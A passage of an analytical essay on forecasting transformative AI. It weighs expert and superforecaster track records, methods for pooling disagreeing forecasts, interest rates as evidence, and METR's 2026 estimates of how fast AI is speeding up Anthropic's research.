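Marcus has been right, though, to doubt forecasts of imminent AGI. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that they were always "widely off the mark". Musk's date passed without AI that everyone agreed was smarter than any human, and the former OpenAI engineer whom Cal Newport heard about in 2023 was wrong to expect runaway self-improvement within months. Sceptics have done badly when they named something AI couldn't do, but much better when they doubted that AI was about to transform the world.

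### From test scores to the economy

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks people who made the first prediction have clearly been correct. That makes the lack of disruption more puzzling to him, and he asks where the growth and job losses are.

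Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment, but he and most other forecasters had not expected any by now. *AI 2027* also places its largest changes later. If people who expect a transformation by 2035 and people who don't both predict an ordinary economy in 2026, then seeing one is hardly evidence for either view. It does count against people who promised visible effects sooner, as Altman did with agents.

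Some measures of AI use have exceeded forecasts. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. These figures suggest that customers find AI useful, which test scores can't establish, but they still fall far short of an industrial revolution. As the case of Hinton's radiologists shows, employment in a job can keep rising even as a machine takes over the task people most associate with it.

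### Whether skill carries over

Forecasters earn their reputations on short-term questions. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but a ten-year forecast covers a period twelve times as long as 300 days.

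The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on short-run questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate people were about as worried about AI as the least accurate. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Recent accuracy is therefore little help in choosing whose long-range view to adopt. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, which will provide a somewhat longer test. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

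AI systems are now another source of forecasts. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on the institute's own test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, explains that "parity" means statistically indistinguishable. It also compares tournament wins to exhibition matches. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts used for comparison need to be kept up to date.

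In the best head-to-head comparison, from Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 comparison, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

AI roughly matches very good human forecasters on ordinary questions about elections, prices and laws, but this doesn't show that it can forecast AI progress. Alexander describes AI progress as an anomaly because methods that work everywhere else keep producing forecasts that are too slow, and AI forecasters have made this error too. Since these systems read the same news and apply similar base rates, their agreement about transformative AI would not be independent confirmation.

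### What the record is worth as a likelihood ratio

The four AI questions from 2022 can show how much a record of this kind should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a fast view of AI progress gives the experts' probabilities and a slow view gives the superforecasters'. The likelihood ratio in favour of the fast view is then 8.6/2.3, or 3.7, on the Olympiad question, and 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 on the other three. If the questions were independent, the combined ratio would be the product of the four, about 65.

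The four questions are not independent, because models that are good at one kind of test tend to be good at the others. Alexander cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores. Suppose that forecasting errors overlap to the same degree, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two questions. Under a standard formula for overlapping measurements, four questions then count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent ones. The typical ratio for one question is 2.8, and 2.8 to the power 1.2 is about 3.4. The true figure is probably closer to 3.4 than to 65.

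That is evidence for fast progress on tests. To judge whether it is also evidence for transformative AI within ten years, a forecaster has to estimate how likely fast progress would be if transformative AI were coming in that time, and how likely if it weren't. The table shows the likelihood ratio for three values of the second probability, with the first set at 90%.

| Chance of fast progress if no transformation is coming | Questions overlap (3.4) | Questions are independent (65) |
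|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the middle row, for example, if a transformation is coming, the record is 0.9 × 3.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.16 times as probable as under the slow view alone. If one isn't coming, the record is 0.4 × 3.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.96 times as probable. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.6.

No record of test scores, however long, could raise the ratio in that row above 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Two people can accept every score in the record and still differ in how much they should change their forecasts. Someone who thinks machines could ace every exam while hospitals and factories operate much as before belongs in the bottom row and should hardly change their forecast. Someone who thinks such machines would almost inevitably remake the economy belongs in the top row and should change theirs a good deal.

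## Combining experts who disagree

In late 2026, published median forecasts for when machines could do most human work ranged from 2027 to 2098. Someone who can't tell which experts are right may want to combine their forecasts into one, but the result means little if the experts were answering different questions, as many of them were.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down by much. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive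 before 2028.

The group had been much less certain of this a few months earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August edition, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed little. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher then fell from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

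The main reason for the change was a November report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Several prominent people became more alarmed at about the same time, but they were not independent witnesses. Of the three quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one is Kokotajlo, another works for METR, and the third is married to the second. Anthropic had also redacted the most important evidence, so most readers had to trust METR's summary of it. In the same month, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

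LEAP's experts expect AGI much later. The questions they answered in April and May 2026 defined it as an AI system on public sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

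The 2050 date applies only if the panel comes to agree this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance of agreement gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% by about 2057. This conversion is rough because the median answers to separate questions may not match any one person's view.

The broadest survey of researchers is also the oldest. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses, which it collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of those invited replied. People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

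Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, even on versions of the question that include a robotics test.

| Forecasters | When they answered | Milestone | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than the best human AI researchers | No large deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
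| Metaculus volunteers | By early 2026 | AI passes a fixed list of tests | None | About 2030 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
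| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that every group had moved its predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years, but that none looked especially reliable.

### How the question changes the answer

In one survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. The forecasts were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would use them for, so slow adoption explains the 56-year gap only if respondents misread the question. Perhaps they pictured exam questions when they read "task" and nurses or judges when they read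 "occupation". The organisers say the reason is unclear.

AI Impacts also asks for forecasts in two ways. It asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. People often answer the two questions inconsistently. Someone might name 2045 as the year by which the chance reaches 50%, but put the chance by 2045 at only 35% when asked directly.

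LEAP had a different problem in 2025, when it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario was nearly AGI, so people who expected less progress had no suitable option. The question also asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average answer for one scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as that scenario's probability. But someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would also answer 23%, even if they thought it had no chance of being the right one. The institute corrected its wording after the criticism.

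Even LEAP's clearer questions can produce answers that are surprising when compared. On average, its experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will be at least comparable to that of agriculture, which they classed as a "technology of the millennium". Yet their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. The first figure is an average, which a few enthusiasts can pull up, while the second comes from medians. The gap may also exist because AI could transform society without meeting such a demanding definition of AGI.

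AGI might exist for years before it changes much. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but only a 50% chance that it will actually be doing half of them less than ten years after it reaches that level. If the delay doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, his figures imply roughly a 20% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work by the end of 2036. On that question he is much closer to the sceptics than his date for AGI suggests.

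### Averaging probabilities or odds

Suppose two experts answer the same question, and one gives transformative AI a 1% chance within ten years while the other gives it 50%. The ordinary average is 25.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied. The odds are 1/99 and 1, so the geometric mean is about 1/10, or a probability of about 9%.

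The ordinary average is correct if one expert understands how the world works, the other doesn't, and the forecaster has no idea which. The event then has a 1% chance half the time and a 50% chance the other half, so its overall chance is 25.5%.

The geometric mean of the experts' odds is more defensible if they share a general view and have the same evidence but each misjudges how strong that evidence is. Such a mistake multiplies an expert's odds by some factor. If one expert overstates the evidence sevenfold and the other understates it by as much, the geometric mean cancels the errors exactly, but the ordinary average doesn't.

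The geometric mean of odds also gives the same answer whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose both experts see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The 1% becomes 4% and the 50% becomes 80%, and pooling these gives 29%, the same as updating the pooled 9% directly. With ordinary averages, the experts' new probabilities average 42%, but updating the pooled 25.5% gives 58%. These two results match only if the forecaster also gives more weight to the expert who was less surprised by the evidence.

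But one overconfident expert can dominate a geometric mean. If the first expert says one in a million instead of 1%, the geometric mean falls from 9% to 0.1%, while the ordinary average falls only from 25.5% to 25%. An expert who says zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others say. The ordinary average has the opposite fault, since it barely changes even when a sceptic has excellent reasons for saying one in a million instead of 1%.

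For near-term transformative AI, the ordinary average is usually the better choice. The experts' estimates differ mainly because they disagree about how the world works (for example, whether self-improving AI would soon run into bottlenecks), not just because of random error. But the weights don't have to be equal, and adding more forecasters doesn't always help. In the Metaculus comparison between professional forecasters and bots, Wilson reports that a team of the ten best bots finished almost level with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots was about 12 points a question behind.

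Pooled forecasts have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms, where events mostly happened about as often as the forecasts implied. However, the analysis found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas, and the questions concerned events that were years away at most.

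A single pooled date also leaves out a great deal of uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between LEAP's experts and each expert's own uncertainty each accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. Someone who adopts a typical expert's range of dates therefore misses the half that comes from disagreement. If variation means variance, the full range should be about 40% wider than that expert's.

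### The base rate inside an expert's opinion

Suppose a forecaster starts at 2.6%, a figure based on the number of years of AI research, and hears an expert say 20%. Lowering the expert's figure because great transformations are rare would count the base rate twice, since a competent expert has already allowed for their rarity.

The forecaster should work out how far the evidence moved the expert. If the expert also started at 2.6% and ended at 20%, the odds went from 0.027 to 0.25, so the expert's evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 9.4. Applying that ratio to the forecaster's own 2.6% also gives 20%, and no further discount is needed. If the forecaster has a good reason to start at 0.5% instead, the same ratio gives only 4.5%.

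Suppose a second expert also starts at 2.6% and ends at 20%. Any average of the two is 20%, which is the right answer if they relied on the same evidence. If they relied on completely different evidence, the forecaster should multiply the starting odds by 9.4 twice, which gives a probability of 70%.

If two people start at 50% and each reaches 80% from separate evidence, their combined evidence supports 94%. Averaging their forecasts gives only 80%, as if they had just one person's evidence. Some pooling methods correct for this by pushing the average towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremising.

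The usual formula raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. This works when people started near 50% but can fail badly for improbable claims. Squaring the odds for the two experts at 20% gives 6%, although their combined evidence might justify 70%. The correction should move the forecast away from the base rate, not from 50%. In arguments about AI, however, experts share so much evidence and possibly so many errors that the forecast should usually move only a little.

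### The experts who would not move

If experts disagree because they have different evidence, a long discussion ought to bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a 2024 project on the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It had a group of experts worried about AI argue at length with eleven sceptics. Neither group moved much, and at the end the worried group put the risk at about 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

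One of the participants explains in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. Another commenter thought the result was mostly selection bias, because people chosen for extreme views will still hold them afterwards. The selection is a good reason not to treat 20% and 0.12% as typical of AI experts and superforecasters, but it doesn't explain why hearing the other side's best arguments had so little effect on either group.

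The two groups' final probabilities differ by a factor of about 200 in odds. The groups may have started from different priors or disagreed about the strength of the arguments, but either difference alone would have to account for the whole factor. We can't tell from the final probabilities how much each contributed, though both probably played a part.

One of the sceptics says the groups were surprisingly close about what might happen over 1,000 years. He adds that his side found even a risk of 0.1% to 1% frightening and thought the problem neglected. So they disagreed much more about how soon disaster might come than about whether it could. One of the two subject experts among the sceptics had reached a similar view about jobs, and thinks AI can get most of the way to replacing people much more easily than all of the way.

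Pooling can't resolve a disagreement this large. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, so the choice of method affects the combined forecast about as much as anything the participants said.

A better approach might be to have both sides forecast smaller events that can be checked sooner. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Their estimates for the largest, the death of a tenth of humanity, are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Nobody could score a forecast of extinction in time to use the result, but forecasts of the smaller disasters could show within a few years which side is better calibrated.

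### Deference and the Bank of Japan

Forecasters who find their own argument for near-term transformative AI convincing have to decide how much weight to give the experts who reject it. The case for deferring is that people who are wrong also find their arguments convincing. If ten equally well-informed and careful people have considered the question, a forecaster's own opinion is one of eleven and no more likely to be right than the others. The software developer Hal Finney connected this with Sagan's maxim, writing that departing from the majority requires "a high degree of justification" and that finding one's own opinion sound is not enough.

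Yudkowsky calls this attitude "modest epistemology" and thinks it makes people ignore mistakes they could easily see. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he blamed for the loss of trillions of dollars after reading economics blogs. A modest person would have assumed that the bank's officials knew better. In 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the bank began creating large amounts of money. Yudkowsky says that Japan's inflation-adjusted output, which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3%.

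In *Epistemics*, Thorstad replies that the data don't support this story. He cites Matthew Barnett, who checked official figures and found that real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the worldwide recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, with no visible change in trend after Kuroda took over. Unemployment fell, but it had already been falling at about the same rate. A newspaper article that Yudkowsky cites as confirmation discusses jobs but doesn't mention real output.

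Scott Sumner, the blogger who doubted the figure of trillions, still believes the new policy raised output. Yudkowsky may therefore have been right about the direction of the policy's effect but wrong about its size. Many sceptics say the same about believers in near-term transformative AI.

Another problem with using the example to argue against deference is that Yudkowsky chose it himself. One success, even a clear one, wouldn't show how often amateurs are right when they think experts have made a mistake. He was also partly deferring, because he trusted some economists over others, as every outsider who wants to defer must do when experts disagree.

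### When experts cover the whole range

Hanania asks what a non-expert should do when the experts' answers cover almost every possibility. In a 2022 survey, the researchers who gave a chance of human extinction by 2100 put it anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, with answers spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers said 1% or less, half said 10% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania thinks people can usually trust an expert consensus, but that here "the field can't agree on anything".

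Answers this scattered are weak evidence. If researchers would give much the same range of answers whether the danger was large or small, those answers have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a non-expert should stay near their prior until they find arguments they can check for themselves. But a non-expert who is almost certain either way has to explain how they know something that most researchers apparently don't.

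Karnofsky points out in *AI Timelines* that there is no mature field of experts in forecasting transformative AI. The subject draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics and history, and no job or degree covers them all. He compares relying on AI researchers alone to relying on solar or oil companies for forecasts of climate change. Many people would prefer to wait for a consensus, and Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who wants to wait until such a field exists, with hundreds or thousands of experts who have criticised one another's work. He agrees with the sceptic that the current discussion is too small and insular.

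Karnofsky also objects that if everyone ignored ideas that lack a consensus, no fringe idea could become accepted. But this is only a reason for somebody to study such ideas. Most fringe ideas are false, so a non-expert still has good reason to start with a low probability when there is no consensus.

Alexander's forecasts give some weight to views he doesn't hold. He puts a 25% chance on AGI arriving after 2045, partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly because some smart people think AI will develop like a normal technology. When members of the AI Futures Project disagreed, he sided with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons". Since he says he mostly defers to that group, anyone who pools his forecast with theirs counts much of their judgment twice.

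This practice amounts to taking a weighted average. Suppose a believer's own model puts the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 70%, and she gives a quarter of the weight to a sceptical view that puts it at 5%. Her forecast becomes 54%. A sceptic whose own model puts the chance at 2%, and who gives the same weight to a 70% view, ends up at 19%. Averaging lowers the believer's forecast by about a quarter but raises the sceptic's more than ninefold. To stay near 2%, the sceptic would have to be more than 98% sure that the believers' model is wrong.

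The method's weakness is that it provides no way to set the weights. A forecaster who gives a quarter of their weight to every view that smart people hold will have none left after four views. Forecasters can also determine the answer by choosing which views to include.

### What market prices could reveal

Market prices also pool opinions, weighted by how much money people are willing to risk. Sarma and colleagues count investment in AI among the inputs with predictive value, because investors lose money when they are wrong. But heavy investment shows only that investors expect AI to be profitable, and AI could be very profitable without changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

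Interest rates are a more direct test. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so expecting explosive growth should push up real (after-inflation) interest rates. In a simple textbook model, the real rate is roughly people's impatience plus the growth they expect. With impatience of 1% a year and expected growth of 2%, it is about 3%. If everyone were sure that growth was about to reach 30%, it would be about 31%. Even a 10% chance of such growth in the coming year would raise the rate to about 5%. Expecting extinction would also raise rates, since there is no point in saving money you won't live to spend.

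On this argument, if long-term real rates stay in their usual range, investors as a group don't expect transformative AI soon. Rate changes in the hours after a company releases a powerful new model could provide a sharper test, because fewer other things move rates over a few hours than over a year. If the release persuades investors that explosive growth is closer, long-term real rates should rise. A fall would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that investors now expect less growth or that they fear losing their jobs and want to save more.

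There are good reasons not to read much into these prices. Bond traders may not have thought about transformative AI, and they have no obvious advantage over the superforecasters who underestimated AI progress. An investor who expects it can bet that rates will rise, but may lose money for years unless other investors come to agree. A bet on extinction never pays. If the gains from AI go to a few owners, most people have no reason to save less. Rates can also rise because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, even if AI later disappoints.

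Ordinary interest rates should lower a forecast of transformative AI within ten years, but by less if investors are likely to miss it coming. Suppose the forecast is 10%, and rates would look ordinary 90% of the time if transformative AI were more than ten years away. If rates would look ordinary only 30% of the time when it was closer, seeing ordinary rates lowers the forecast to 3.6%. If investors are inattentive enough that this 30% is really 70%, the forecast falls only to 8%.

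## How much the evidence of 2025 and 2026 moves the starting probability

By late 2026, a forecaster who had started at a few per cent had two years of new results. How much those results should change her estimate depends on which alternative she compares with the believers' view. If the alternative is that AI soon stops improving, the results strongly support the believers. But some sceptics expect AI to keep improving fast and still change the world slowly, and they would also have predicted much of the new evidence.

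### What a responsible sceptic believes

Williams calls this position "responsible AI scepticism" and is broadly sympathetic to it. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly. They don't dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stall, or deny that AI can do things it is clearly on course to do. They also don't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. Williams counts Arvind Narayanan and Steven Pinker among them, although Pinker's 2023 doubts about what language models would learn fit the description rather badly.

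These sceptics start from the principle that changes this large and fast almost never happen. They then argue that AI will take over its own development more slowly than believers expect, that highly capable systems will be uneven and less powerful, and that society will take longer to change. Williams thinks none of these arguments is decisive, so a responsible sceptic must accept that the believers might be right. The best arguments dispute only speed and scale, so even if they all succeeded, AI would still be heading in the direction the believers describe.

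Some sceptics do dispute the direction. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. That is a much stronger claim, and people who have said AI could never do particular things have often been wrong.

A forecast with a deadline, though, has to be right about speed as well as direction. If a believer expects the transformation in five years and events move a third as fast as she assumed, it comes in fifteen, and her forecast for the next ten years is wrong. A sceptic can therefore agree with Williams about the direction and still give near-term transformative AI a low probability.

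### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. Williams reports that on software tasks it has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three or four months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) used a sizeable share of companies' computing power. In November, METR still found exponential growth in some abilities.

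The latest horizon estimates are imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR, where she works, had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too low. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that range spans more than a year of progress. METR has since added much longer tasks, but it acknowledges that the problem remains in the title of its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

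Test tasks are also tidier than real work, which is Naam's main objection to the famous charts. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October the company's agents completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably around two or three hours, far below the 12 hours METR had measured for another company's model in February.

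The same records also contain evidence that favors believers. In March the two success rates were 23% and 13%. So OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, and their horizon at that modest level of reliability had at least doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% reliability, which matters more when nobody checks the work. He is right that the charts exaggerate what AI can do in an office, but its performance there is also improving quickly.

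None of this does much to separate believers from responsible sceptics, who also expect AI to get better. They disagree about whether AI will speed up AI research, and the most detailed evidence on that comes from Anthropic. In September the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, on a measure it calls the R&D Automation Index. The rise is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, people still supervised the work, and a larger share for Claude doesn't necessarily mean faster progress.

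Anthropic's public statements about its pace seem to conflict with what outsiders found. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though this claim covers only well-specified tasks.

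| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| The private version of that report | Just under 2 |
| Anthropic's technical document for Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from benchmark scores that include unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
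| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Some of these figures differ because they cover different models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Another difference is that METR's headline figure covers every cause of faster progress, whereas Anthropic's August statement was about the effect of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's overall pace could therefore have doubled even if AI alone had less than doubled it.

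Even so, Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was misleading. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version the company thought it "plausible" that it had passed a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Few readers of the public wording would have guessed a figure so close to 2. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

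The lower figure of 1.4 is harder to explain. METR suggests that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have understated their abilities, or that those models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so "about twice as fast" is a judgement rather than a precise measurement.

Anthropic's staff give far higher numbers. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months before with an earlier model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers such polls very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, a twelvefold speedup on 55% of the work, with the rest unchanged, would make the company only about twice as fast. Respondents to a broader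 survey that METR (2026) published in May typically said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer the speed-up from code instead. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa (2026) calculates from this that researchers are more than twice as productive. His result depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it, and some of his colleagues disagree.

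Since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, outsiders have to treat the assessment largely as testimony. It is fairly good testimony, because METR took no payment for the work and has a record of criticising the company. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was so weak. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and one member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic.

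Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full.

### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

A doubled pace does not yet amount to recursive self-improvement. METR heard that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and can't yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses what would have to happen next. The note is about a new paper that models whether feedback could make the acceleration self-sustaining.

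Whether progress speeds up depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. Suppose each generation of AI makes research 40% faster, but the following generation takes 60% more research to build. Each generation then takes 1.14 times as long as the one before (1.6/1.4), so progress slows down even though AI is helping more and more. If the following generation takes only 20% more research, each wait is 86% as long as the one before, and a first wait of twelve months shrinks to under eight by the fourth.

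METR's evidence gives believers some support. Because of diminishing returns, METR had thought a marked acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI labour is the obvious candidate for that input. METR also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it says it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

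If AI will take over most AI research within a few years, an acceleration this large by late 2026 might have had a 60% chance. If AI will remain mainly an assistant, the chance might have been 20%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. A figure above 60% for the first case would be generous, because even Ryan Greenblatt, whom Williams cites for the view that automated research would dramatically speed up progress, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If the true acceleration is only 1.3, good research tools could easily explain it, and the ratio is close to 1.

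### Mathematical proofs and poor judgement

Superintelligence would have to beat the best people at virtually every mental task, and mathematics is where AI has come closest. If the recent proofs are correct, the gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas is much narrower than many sceptics expected. Todd had also expected a wide gap, which is partly why he put the chance of AI solving a great open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

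Neither of the most famous proofs is completely settled. Williams describes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as computer-checked, while Todd says it still awaits formal validation. Both can be right, because a computer can confirm that every step follows from the ones before, but people still have to confirm that the statement it checked is the problem mathematicians wanted solved.

Sources conflict on whether the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has been verified. Williams says that someone has independently verified it, and links to the website of the community around Lean, a program for checking proofs. Common Dreams called the claim unverified at about the same time, without citing a source. Williams is more specific, so the proof is probably sound, but specialists have had only a few days to study it. How much credit belongs to AI is also unclear, since Levent Alpöge, who announced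 the proof, is himself a mathematician.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers. METR's November tests included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports these results and adds that they did not surprise Sayash Kapoor. Choosing a good research direction also takes this kind of judgement, so the weakness could slow AI's takeover of its own development.

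Suppose the proofs had a 60% chance of appearing by now if superintelligence is a few years away, and a 30% chance if AI is going to remain uneven, a ratio of 2. Poor judgement at this stage might have a 60% chance if superintelligence is that close and a 90% chance if AI is going to remain uneven, a ratio of 2/3. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.3. The proofs are astonishing, but they are stronger evidence that AI can excel at mathematics than that it will soon do so in every field.

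### Revenue without a boom

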